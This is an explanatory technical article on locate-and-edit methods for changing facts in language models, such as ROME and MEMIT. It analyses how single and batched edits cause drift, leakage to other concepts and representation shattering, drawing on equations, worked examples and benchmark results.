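# Drift of Stored Value Vectors in Locate-and-Edit Changes to Language Models

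## How locate-and-edit methods change what a model recalls

A locate-and-edit method (many papers write "locate-then-edit") changes a fact that a language model recalls by rewriting a small part of the model's weights, without retraining the model. The method finds where in the network the model looks up the fact, computes a new vector for that lookup to output, and alters the weights to produce it. This is useful because retraining a large model to correct one outdated fact is far too expensive, and ordinary fine-tuning on the correction tends to damage other knowledge. However, the new vector can also shift how the model represents the subject's other properties or similar subjects. These unwanted shifts are called drift, and most locate-and-edit methods include a term that limits them.

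Researchers in this area treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. In "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", the subject is "The Space Needle", the relation is "is in downtown" and the object is "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, for example with "Paris". Researchers often test edits with false facts like this because the model is unlikely to have learned them already, so they can attribute a success to the edit.

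### The MLP as a memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token with a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two vectors to every hidden state. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 XL, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of the locate-and-edit research began, has 1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers.

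The MLP has two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In GPT-2 XL, the first matrix expands the 1,600 numbers to 6,400, and the second reduces them back to 1,600. Locate-and-edit methods change the second matrix, called $W$ here.

The idea that these blocks act as memories goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020). The paper noted that MLPs hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, though most research had focused on attention. In its account, each of the roughly 6,400 neurons in the middle of a block is a separate memory. The neuron's incoming weights form a key that detects some pattern in the text, and its outgoing weights form a value that pushes the output towards certain words. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and had graduate students examine the texts that triggered each key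 most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as text ending in a time range.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the matrix as a whole instead. Here the key $k$ is the entire vector of 6,400 numbers entering $W$, the value $v$ is the vector of 1,600 numbers coming out, and recall is one multiplication:

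$$Wk = v$$

The mathematics comes from the linear associative memory, which dates from 1972. Given many keys and their intended values, the task is to find the matrix that maps the keys to the values with the least squared error. As Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) note in *KnowledgeDebugger*, the whole-matrix reading allows infinitely many keys, while the per-neuron reading has a fixed number. In the example, the key at the end of "Space Needle" identifies the subject, and the value carries what the model recalls about it, including Seattle. "Value" here does not mean a moral value or a "value" vector inside attention.

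### Causal tracing

GPT-2 XL computes hundreds of hidden states for even a short prompt, one for each token at each layer, so Meng and colleagues needed a way to find the ones that carry the fact. Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. The first run is normal, and the experimenter saves every hidden state. In the second, random noise corrupts the vectors for the subject's tokens, which usually makes the correct answer much less likely. In a Space Needle trace by Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The third run uses the same noise, but the experimenter restores one hidden state to its saved value. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that state carried the information.

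Meng and colleagues added noise to GPT-2 XL's computation on 1,000 facts it knew, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring just the hidden state at layer 15 for the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. They then restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

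In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced two newer models, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found the same site, the early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token.

The evidence is against using tracing to find the best layer to edit. Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, at a range of layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding each fact's tracing result raised that to 94.8%. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that reached the same conclusion on further models. The traces are also unstable. When Benz and colleagues reworded a Space Needle prompt from "is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown", the traced layer moved from 18 to 14. In practice, people treat the layer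 as a setting to tune. Park and Jo, for instance, chose theirs by trying edits and measuring the results. Locate-and-edit methods therefore locate facts somewhat less precisely than their name suggests, although the general region is well supported.

### ROME: one fact at a time

Meng and colleagues based an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on this account. In GPT-2 XL, ROME changes the matrix $W$ only in layer 18, and it works in three steps.

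To read the key, ROME runs the model on text that ends in "Space Needle" and records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token. This vector depends slightly on the preceding text, so ROME averages it over twenty short random prefixes to get the key $k_*$. The model reads from left to right, so nothing after the name can affect the key. Questions about the Space Needle's city, architect and height therefore share the same key, and one value must work for all of them.

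*Find the target value.* Leave the weights alone for now. Replace the output of $W$ at that token with a free vector $z$, let the later layers run as usual, and adjust $z$ by gradient descent until the model predicts "Paris" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". In symbols, the search looks for the $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right)$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $x_j$ is one of $N$ random prefixes, $o^*$ is the new object and $P_z$ is the model's probability with $z$ in place. The full objective adds a penalty, based on KL divergence, against changing what the model takes the subject to be. The search runs for at most 20 steps, and its result is the target value $v_*$.

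*Write it into the weights.* The old matrix returns $Wk_*$ for this key, so the missing part is the residual $r = v_* - Wk_*$. ROME adds it with one closed-form update:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Here $\hat W$ is the edited matrix and $\top$ marks a transpose, which turns a column of numbers into a row. $C$ is the covariance of keys, a 6,400 by 6,400 table of how strongly each pair of key entries tends to occur together. ROME estimates it once, by averaging $kk^\top$ over 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text without first subtracting the mean, so $C$ is called "uncentred". The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that $\hat W$ maps $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ reduces the fraction to $r$, which gives $\hat Wk_* = Wk_* + r = v_*$. The change is called "rank-one" because it is a column times a row.

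The formula comes from a constrained least-squares problem. Many matrices send $k_*$ to $v_*$, and ROME uses the one that changes the values of existing keys least, in total squared error. If $K_0$ is the matrix with those keys as columns and $\Delta$ is the change in $W$, the problem is to minimise $\|\Delta K_0\|^2$ subject to $\Delta k_* = r$. Setting the derivative to zero, with a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for the constraint, gives $\Delta K_0K_0^\top = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $K_0K_0^\top$ is $C$ up to a constant, $\Delta$ must be some column vector times $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$, and the constraint fixes that column vector. The constant cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction, so the update can be computed without knowing how many memories the layer holds.

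The edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card, but it does not quite reproduce natural recall. Benz and colleagues used ROME to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany in GPT-2 XL, then read off the most likely next tokens at each layer. Before the edit, nothing pointing to South Africa reached the top ten until layer 39. After it, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. This is a single case, but it suggests that the new value pushes the model towards its answer more strongly than a learned value does.

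### MEMIT: many facts in one update

ROME inserts one fact per update. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands at once with a method called MEMIT. With that many facts they gave up the demand that every new key return its target exactly, and minimised a sum instead. In the terms of Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, the sum has a memorisation term and a preservation term:

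$$\underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{u}\|\hat Wk_i - v_i\|^2}_{\text{memorisation}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_k\,\|\hat Wk - Wk\|^2}_{\text{preservation}}$$

The first term runs over the $u$ new facts, each with its key $k_i$ and target value $v_i$. The second is the average change in the value returned for ordinary keys $k$, which protects other facts, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much that protection counts. For GPT-J the setting is 15,000. The solution is again closed-form:

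$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\left(\lambda C + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

with the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and their residuals as the columns of $R$.

For a single fact, MEMIT's update simplifies to ROME's with $\lambda$ added to the denominator. MEMIT therefore writes slightly less than the full residual, and its update becomes ROME's as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. When Gupta and colleagues ran both methods on one layer of GPT-2 XL, one fact at a time, ROME scored 89.57 overall and MEMIT scored 89.51.

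MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, on the reasoning that many small changes do less harm than one large one. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. The gradient search now finds a target for the hidden state as it leaves layer 8. The method edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the change needed to reach that target, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Gupta and colleagues argue that this spreading is separate from the objective, and they tested MEMIT on a single layer. Batches of up to about 1,000 facts worked in GPT-2 XL and up to about 4,000 in GPT-J, but only up to 256 in Llama-2-7B.

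ROME and MEMIT date from 2022 and were first tested on models that are now small and old, but they matter because later methods keep the same basic procedure. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes an optimised residual followed by a least-squares write as the standard procedure for short facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adopts MEMIT's objective and puts a weight on each of its two terms, memorisation and preservation. This weighted objective gives ROME as the memorisation weight goes to infinity, and AlphaEdit, an influential method from 2025, as the preservation weight does.

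### Measuring an edit

Three measures of an edit have become standard. Efficacy is whether the edit works on its own prompt, so that the model now completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris". Generalisation is whether the edit also works on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity, which some papers call locality, is whether other knowledge stayed the same, so that the model still places a different Seattle landmark in Seattle.

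Most papers measure efficacy, generalisation and specificity on CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for the ROME paper. It has 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert, two paraphrases and ten "neighbourhood" prompts. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, and its neighbourhood prompts ask for the headquarters of other organisations in Ankara. An edit passes on efficacy or generalisation if the new object is more probable than the old one, and on specificity if the old object is still more probable on the neighbourhood prompts. The test for a new fact is lenient because Glasgow only has to be more probable than Ankara, not every other word. In GPT-2 XL, ROME passes on 96.4% of paraphrases, but the new object's average lead over the old one is 62.7 percentage points on paraphrases, compared with 97.9 on the edit's own prompt.

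The other common dataset is ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of questions with true answers, such as the year in which the Panzer 58 entered service. Its scoring is stricter, because the right answer has to be the model's top prediction, but its specificity test is much weaker, because it uses a random unrelated question. Unedited GPT-2 XL got 24.2% of those questions right, and after editing with any of the seven methods in the ROME paper it scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Plain fine-tuning lowered the score by one point on this test and by almost 38 points on CounterFact's neighbours, as the first rows below show.

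| CounterFact, % | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, single edits | Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, 10,000 edits | Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| | ROME, one after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| | MEMIT, all at once | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

After 10,000 successive edits, ROME's scores are all near 50%, which is what choosing randomly between the two objects would give, so the model no longer distinguishes them. MEMIT keeps nearly all of its edits at that scale and loses about ten points of specificity. Even perfect scores on all three measures would not show whether the model still treats the Space Needle as a tower, because paraphrases repeat the edited relation and neighbourhood prompts switch to another subject.

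## What drift is and how a single edit causes it

Drift is any change in the model's internal representations that the edit did not require. An edit that places the Space Needle in Paris has to change some of them, and any further change is drift. A single edit causes drift in two ways. First, the model uses the same key for every question about a subject, so the new value affects all of those answers, not just the edited one. Second, keys overlap, so a change written for one key also alters the values that the matrix returns for others.

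### Where drift appears

Drift can appear at four places, described here in the order the model computes them. The first is the subject's value vector, which the edit changes by the residual $r$. Some of $r$ carries the new location, but the rest may alter what the model recalls about the tower's height, its builder or what kind of thing it is. Meng and colleagues used the term "essence drift" for changes in what the model takes the subject to be. The search for $v_*$ favors any vector that makes the model produce "Paris", so it does not by itself prevent these other changes.

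Drift can also occur in the values returned for other keys. One matrix serves every subject, so rewriting it for the Space Needle can change its output for the Eiffel Tower. This change, called leakage, equals $(\hat W - W)k_j$ for an unedited key $k_j$, and a researcher can calculate it from the weights without running the rest of the model.

Both kinds of change then pass into later hidden states. The altered value is added to the hidden state at the subject's last token, later layers process it, and attention copies parts of it to later tokens. These layers are nonlinear, so a shift can grow, shrink or change direction.

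The last place drift can appear is in the output probabilities, where it is usually called collateral change. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity measure drift only at this point. After an edit, a model can return a very different vector for a Seattle landmark and still rank "Seattle" first. A small shift can also change the top answer if its lead was narrow. A good specificity score is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal vectors have changed little.

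### What does not count as drift

Some changes to other facts correctly follow from the edit. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model's output should also place it in France. *RippleEdits*, a benchmark from *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), uses handwritten lists of the relations that depend on the edited one. For example, changing someone's mother should also change their siblings, aunts and uncles. The benchmark's Relation Specificity test checks that the subject's relations not on the list stay the same.

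Weight growth is also distinct from drift, because a large change to $W$ alters no values if no key has a component along its direction, while a small change alters many if many keys do.

Drift is also easy to confuse with a third problem, in which a paraphrase produces a different key. The words before a subject affect its key, so two phrasings of a question can produce slightly different keys even in an unedited model. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, compared the keys for original and reworded prompts on 500 examples in GPT-J. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25. Edits at later layers also generalised worse. In this problem the edit fails to affect a prompt that it should affect,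 whereas in drift it changes something that it should leave alone.

### One key for every question about the subject

Every question about the Space Needle uses the same key, so when someone asks who built the tower, the model retrieves the vector that ROME computed to produce "Paris".

*Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much damage this does by adding questions to CounterFact about other relations of the edited subject. An edit passes if the model's original answer is still more probable than the newly inserted object. Unedited models score 100% because the answers to preserve are the models' own top predictions. After ROME edits, the score was 41.1% in GPT-2 XL, 48.5% in GPT-J and 53.6% in Llama-2-7B. On the usual specificity test, which asks about neighbouring subjects, ROME lost less than five points in each model, so most of the harm was to other facts about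 the edited subject.

In one example, ROME changed Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL. The edited model then named his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. The new value apparently made the model treat Messi as Chinese in general. The score may understate such damage, because the test for this question compares "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese". An edited model could name a Shanghai club and still pass, as long as "Chinese" stayed improbable.

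If the shared key is responsible, then reading the key somewhere else should change which facts suffer. Liu and colleagues built a method called RETS that reads it at the last token of the relation, by which point the model has seen both the subject and the question. Their results for GPT-2 XL were:

| CounterFact, % | Paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
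| Unedited | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS without its subject constraint | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

The bottom row shows the effect of moving the key with no other protection. The subject's other facts mostly survive, but the model also gives the new answer when asked the same question about other subjects. Adding a constraint on the values of those subjects repairs much of this damage. RETS also edits a later layer than ROME (36 instead of 18), so the comparison changes both the key and the layer. Still, the damage moved from facts that share a subject to facts that share a relation, as the shared-key explanation predicts.

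The new value also makes the model favor the edited answer on questions that chain two facts, where the right answer is something else. He and colleagues edited GPT-J to believe, for example, that the tallest building in the world is the Eiffel Tower, then asked which country the tallest building is in. The right answer is now France, but the model sometimes answered "Eiffel Tower". To count such cases, they removed the edited answer from the model's output and checked whether the right one took its place. With a ROME edit at layer 5, the model answered 85 questions correctly before the removal and 121 after it, so the edited answer had displaced 29.8% of the correct answers. The figure was 3.2% in unedited GPT-J and 55.8% with copies of the edit in six layers.

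*Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) describes FINE-KED, a more recent benchmark focused on this problem. It measures whether an edit succeeds and whether the model retains facts that have the same subject but a different relation.

### How a change leaks to other keys

Leakage comes from the write itself, and it would occur even if $v_*$ were perfect. ROME's rank-one update adds $r\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top / (k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*)$ to $W$, and multiplying this by another key $k_j$ gives the change in that key's value. Since $C$ is symmetric, $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_j$ is the same as $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_j$, and the change in the value is

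$$\hat Wk_j - Wk_j = r\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Because the fraction is a single number, every other concept's value vector moves along the same line as the edited subject's, either in the direction of $r$ or directly opposite to it, and only the distance varies. The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ itself, as intended. It should be close to 1 for a paraphrase that gives the subject a slightly different key, and 0 for every other concept.

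Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same fraction and interpreted it geometrically. They used whitening, which rescales the space of keys so that every direction is equally common. The numerator is the dot product of the two whitened keys, and the denominator is the squared length of the whitened edited key. For an edit to have no leakage onto another concept, that concept's key must be at right angles to the edited key after whitening.

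A small example with two-entry keys shows what the covariance $C$ does. The edited key is $k_* = (1,0)$, with residual $r = (2,-1)$. A related concept has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$, and an unrelated one has $(0,1)$.

If $C$ is the identity matrix $I$, the fraction is the dot product with $k_*$. The related concept receives $0.8r$, or $(1.6, -0.8)$, and the unrelated one receives nothing.

Now suppose that the two entries tend to be large together, so that

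$$C = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $C^{-1}k_* = (2/3, -1/3)$ and the denominator is $2/3$. For the related key, the numerator is $0.8 \times 2/3 - 0.6 \times 1/3 = 1/3$, so it receives $0.5r$. For the unrelated key, the numerator is $-1/3$, so it receives $-0.5r$. Using the covariance therefore reduces the damage to the related concept but damages the unrelated one, which was unaffected before.

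This update still minimises ROME's objective, the average squared change over stored keys. The table compares both updates on a set of keys that has this covariance, with three-quarters of the keys at $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ and one-quarter at $(\sqrt2, -\sqrt2)$.

| | Update computed with $I$ | Update computed with $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change for the related key | $0.8r$ | $0.5r$ |
| Change for the unrelated key | $0$ | $-0.5r$ |
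| Squared error, common stored keys | 10 | 2.5 |
| Squared error, rare stored keys | 10 | 22.5 |
| Average squared error over stored keys | 10 | 7.5 |

Using the covariance lowers the average error by moving error from common keys to rare ones. It doesn't limit the damage to any one concept, and a concept whose key is rare in ordinary text can end up worse off. The update computed with the covariance is also slightly larger than the one computed with $I$, even though its average error is lower. The square root of its summed squared entries is 2.5, compared with 2.24, so the size of a weight change is a poor guide to how much drift it causes.

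Leakage is also not symmetric, because the denominator depends on the edited key. With the same $C$, an edit to the related key would pass 96% of its residual to $(1,0)$, while an edit to $(1,0)$ passes only 50% to the related key.

*TANSAR* (2026) reports a similar gap between the average and the individual case in a simulated associative memory with 1,024 stored items. After an item was deleted from a memory whose keys had correlated meanings, the median change to the other items was 1.8%, but the most similar neighbour changed by 16.1% on average. Centring the keys, a standard correction for what they have in common, lowered the median to 1.2% but raised the neighbour's change to 18.4%. The memory was not a language model, but the result shows that a correction can help most items while making the worst case worse.

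Hu and colleagues computed these fractions in eleven real models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B, for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects. Most were near zero, especially in larger models, but a few were large, and every layer of every model had some overlap. The most extreme cases were in the first layer, where the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky overlapped by more than 0.95, and by 1.00 in GPT-J. This overlap more likely comes from spelling than from meaning. GPT-J's first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention block, so its key depends only on the current token, and two names that end in the same token have identical keys. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", another pair at 1.00, also end alike. The researchers think that such pairs are related in meaning, and note that both men were native Russian speakers. ROME and MEMIT normally edit later layers,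 so these two pairs are weak evidence about typical edits.

Researchers disagree about whether the covariance is needed. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that the unwhitened keys of different subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were already almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.04. Their method, which replaces $C$ with the identity matrix, had almost the same specificity as the closest method that kept $C$ (63.3% compared with 63.8%). It also computes the target value differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the covariance. Hu and colleagues found that the unwhitened keys of two Llama 3 models did not tend towards right angles, but they looked at the last layer, where edits are not usually made.

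The covariance also makes an edit carry over less accurately to paraphrases. In the Qwen model, the keys for a statement, a question and an instruction about the same fact had cosine similarities of 0.88 to 0.92. As Liu and colleagues point out, $C^{-1}$ magnifies small differences between keys when they lie along directions that are rare in ordinary text. The change written for one phrasing differed from the change reaching another by 26.1 units on average with the covariance, and by 17.4 without it. When the target value encoded a single fact, it tolerated random noise of about 92.9 units before the edited answer became unreliable, so the 26.1-unit gap is harmless for an isolated edit. When one value encoded several new facts about the same subject, the tolerance fell to 23.3 units, and the same gap was large enough to break the edit.

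When one update writes several facts, each edited key receives its own residual plus leakage from all the others. *AnyEdit++* (2026), a method for editing longer texts, calls the first part "signal" and the second "crosstalk". To bound the crosstalk at a given key, it multiplies the size of each other residual by the overlap between that residual's key and the given key, then adds up the results. Edits made together can therefore disturb each other as well as unedited facts.

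### Removing a shared key direction

Keys can also overlap because they all share a component in one direction. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when new facts are written along such a direction. They used fine-tuning, which adjusts weights gradually by gradient descent, rather than a locate-and-edit method.

Their main model was a small associative memory with keys of the form

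$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a direction shared by all facts, $e_i$ is a random direction specific to one fact, and $\alpha$, set to 0.5, controls how much the keys share. A first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation step fixes its length, and a second matrix picks one of 32 answers. The researchers trained the memory on two groups of 128 old facts, with the answers to each group drawn from a different half of the 32. They then trained it only on 128 new facts, whose answers all came from the second half.

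Each training step on a new fact moves the hidden state of every old fact in proportion to the overlap between the two facts' keys. This is the same kind of leakage as in ROME, but without the covariance correction. Any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$, so all the old hidden states moved towards the half of the answers that the new facts used. Recall of the old facts with answers in the other half fell to 0.17.

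The researchers then removed the part of the first matrix's update that lay along $\mu$ and left everything else as trained. Recall of those old facts rose from 0.17 to 1.00, so the memory had still held the information. After about 1,000 steps, recall had partly recovered to 0.55 even without this removal, because training reverses some of the shift once the memory has learned the new facts. Removing the part along $\mu$ at that stage raised recall to 0.91.

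Removing the shared part lowered recall of the new facts at step 200 from 0.99 to 0.59, because they also rely on the shared direction. Removal also does not protect the old facts permanently. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part at every training step, the sudden collapse never happened, but after 5,000 steps recall of the old facts was 0.45, slightly below the 0.51 of ordinary training. By then, most of the loss came from drift specific to each fact, which lies outside the shared direction.

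They tried a similar removal on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it recalled 87% of 422 CounterFact facts. After 80 steps of training on facts about invented people, it recalled 28%. Nobody knows the shared key direction in a real model, so the researchers subtracted the largest rank-one component of the update to each weight matrix. In the small memory, this component had almost matched $\mu$ when recall was lowest. In OLMo, the subtraction raised recall of the CounterFact facts to 77%, while subtracting a random component of the same size left it at 28%. The subtraction again reduced recall of the new facts, from 90% to 40% at step 400.

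These figures probably do not carry over to ROME. ROME uses an uncentred covariance, so a direction shared by all keys counts as very common, and $C^{-1}$ reduces leakage along it, just as it protected the common keys in the two-entry example. Fine-tuning has no such correction. The collapse also required many new facts pushing in the same direction. A single edit cannot cause this, but a batch of edits with similar answers might. The results still matter for measuring the effects of edits, because they show that a model's answers can fail almost completely while the facts behind them are still stored.

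## Which related concepts move, and how far

If an edit changes who the model names as president of the United States, the model should also name a new first lady but still give Washington as the capital. Researchers call changes that spread from an edit to other facts ripple effects. A ripple effect is wanted if the new fact requires it, as with the first lady, and unwanted if the old answer is still right, as with the capital. Only unwanted ripple effects are drift. The presidential example comes from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which calls the two kinds "positive" and "negative". *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* uses "ripple effects" only for changes that an edit requires, while *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) uses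 it for unintended ones.

Current methods separate wanted from unwanted changes poorly. Huang and colleagues edited GPT-J with five methods and tested its answers after each edit. On average, the model gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the facts that should have changed, but lost the old answer for 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. The true damage may be greater, because the model could have been wrong about some facts in the second group before the edit, and those cannot count as losses.

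### Why no agreed rule separates them

The handwritten rules in RippleEdits cover 54 relations and reach only facts within two steps of the edited one. Some edits have consequences far beyond that. For example, moving Rome from Italy to France changes the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and much else. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* also says it is unclear how a program could decide which facts an edit should affect.

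Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that handwritten rules cannot fully solve this, because editing a model is a case of belief revision, and philosophers have no single accepted theory of which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts old ones. Some edits leave several possibilities open. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Edits also arrive without context. "The Space Needle is in London" could mean that someone moved the tower last year or that it has always stood there, and these would imply different facts about its history. The right response also depends on what else the model believes, so two models could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same edit.

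Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, turned the problem into a formal argument. To work out what follows from an edit, one has to hold some old facts fixed, and they call this set the deduction anchor. The edit and the anchor together determine everything that should change. The argument can be applied to the edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris:

- Suppose the anchor is empty. The edit alone does not imply that the tower is in France, because that step needs the fact that Paris is in France. The model therefore keeps its old belief that the tower is in the United States, which contradicts the edit once Paris's location comes into play.
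- Suppose instead that the anchor contains every old fact that the edit does not directly contradict. It then includes both "Paris is in France" and "the Space Needle is in the United States". Combined with the edit, one implies that the tower is in France and the other that Paris is in the United States.

An edit request written as a subject, relation and object does not specify which old fact to keep, so somebody has to choose. Liu and colleagues also found that models became less certain which country a city was in after a prompt stated that the city was near one in another country. Llama-2-7B-Chat was more certain of its answers to related questions when the prompt described an event that would bring about the new fact than when it only stated the fact. These tests changed only the prompt, so the uncertainty came from the request, not from damage to the weights.

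### Representation shattering

One way around the problem is to train a model on an artificial world in which the right consequences of an edit are known. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (ICML 2025), Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues arranged 2,048 numbered entities in a ring in three different random orders. In each order, every entity has eight relations, one for each neighbour up to four steps away in either direction, which makes 24 relations in all. The researchers then trained a two-layer transformer on sequences that go from entity to entity along these relations.

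If an edit changes an entity's next neighbour, the entity's other relations in the same order may have to change too. The other two orders are independent of it, so nothing in them should change. For each edit, the researchers changed a fact in one order, let the editing method use facts from a second for protection, and used the third only for testing.

Before any edits, the model recalled 93.7% to 99.4% of facts, depending on the order. It did almost as well on facts that were missing from its training data but that it could infer by reversing a known relation, and it scored 79.3% to 93.5% on unseen chains of two relations. The model had therefore learned more than a list of facts. Its hidden states for the entities also formed rings that matched the orders.

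To measure how much an edit distorts these rings, the researchers compared the distances between entities before and after it:

$$R = \frac{\|D_* - D_\varnothing\|_F}{\|D_\varnothing\|_F}$$

$D_\varnothing$ is a table of the distance between every pair of entity representations in the unedited model, and $D_*$ is the same table after the edit. The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. $R$ is 0 if no distances change. This happens even if all the representations shift or rotate together, which could still ruin the model's answers. $R$ is 1 if every distance doubles, or if all the entities collapse onto one point.

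In the main experiment, the researchers replaced true facts with false ones. An edit's distance is the number of steps around the ring from the old answer to the new one. They made 25 edits at each distance. The table shows the results for ROME and MEMIT. "Test order" means the order that neither the edit nor the method's protection used, and recall is shown as a change in percentage points.

| Method and order | Measure | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 |
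|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, edited order | $R$ | 1.80 | 21.93 | 26.22 | 27.90 |
| | Recall | −1.5 | −67.0 | −77.1 | −77.9 |
| ROME, test order | $R$ | 1.84 | 21.89 | 26.52 | 28.68 |
| | Recall | −1.8 | −67.0 | −76.1 | −77.9 |
| MEMIT, test order | $R$ | 1.85 | 7.49 | 8.35 | 7.70 |
| | Recall | −1.2 | −51.9 | −64.0 | −70.3 |

Using ROME to insert a single false fact four steps from the truth left the model unable to recall most of the facts it had learned, including facts in an order unrelated to the edit. Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. The published values of $R$ have no unit. If they are plain ratios, a value of 27.90 would mean that distances grew roughly 28-fold. They seem more likely to be percentages, since an $R$ of 1.80 came with almost no loss of recall, but comparisons between edits hold either way.

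With ROME, most of the increase in distortion comes between distances 1 and 2. With MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET (another locate-and-edit method), $R$ jumps at distance 2 and then stays roughly flat. These results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that distortion grows with distance for every method they tried.

Edits that correct mistakes also did harm. When the researchers used ROME to replace a wrong answer with the true one, recall fell by about 22 points on average in all three orders, and accuracy on chains of two relations fell by about 30. A contradiction between the new fact and the old ones cannot be the cause, because a true answer fits the rest of the ring. The size of the loss depended heavily on the method. MEMIT's corrections lowered recall on the test order by 6.5 points, and PMET's lowered it by 2.0. ROME corrections that distorted the representations more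 also lowered accuracy more, and $R$ accounted for about 90% of the variation in the loss ($r^2 = 0.905$).

### Months and cities in real models

Nishi and colleagues then looked for the same effect in Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose hidden states for the months form a ring. They edited statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. Eight months after January is September, so an edit at distance 1 changes the answer to August, one at distance 2 to July, and one at distance 3 to June. For each distance they made 36 edits with MEMIT, in batches of four. The ring became more distorted as the distance grew, and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, gradually fell.

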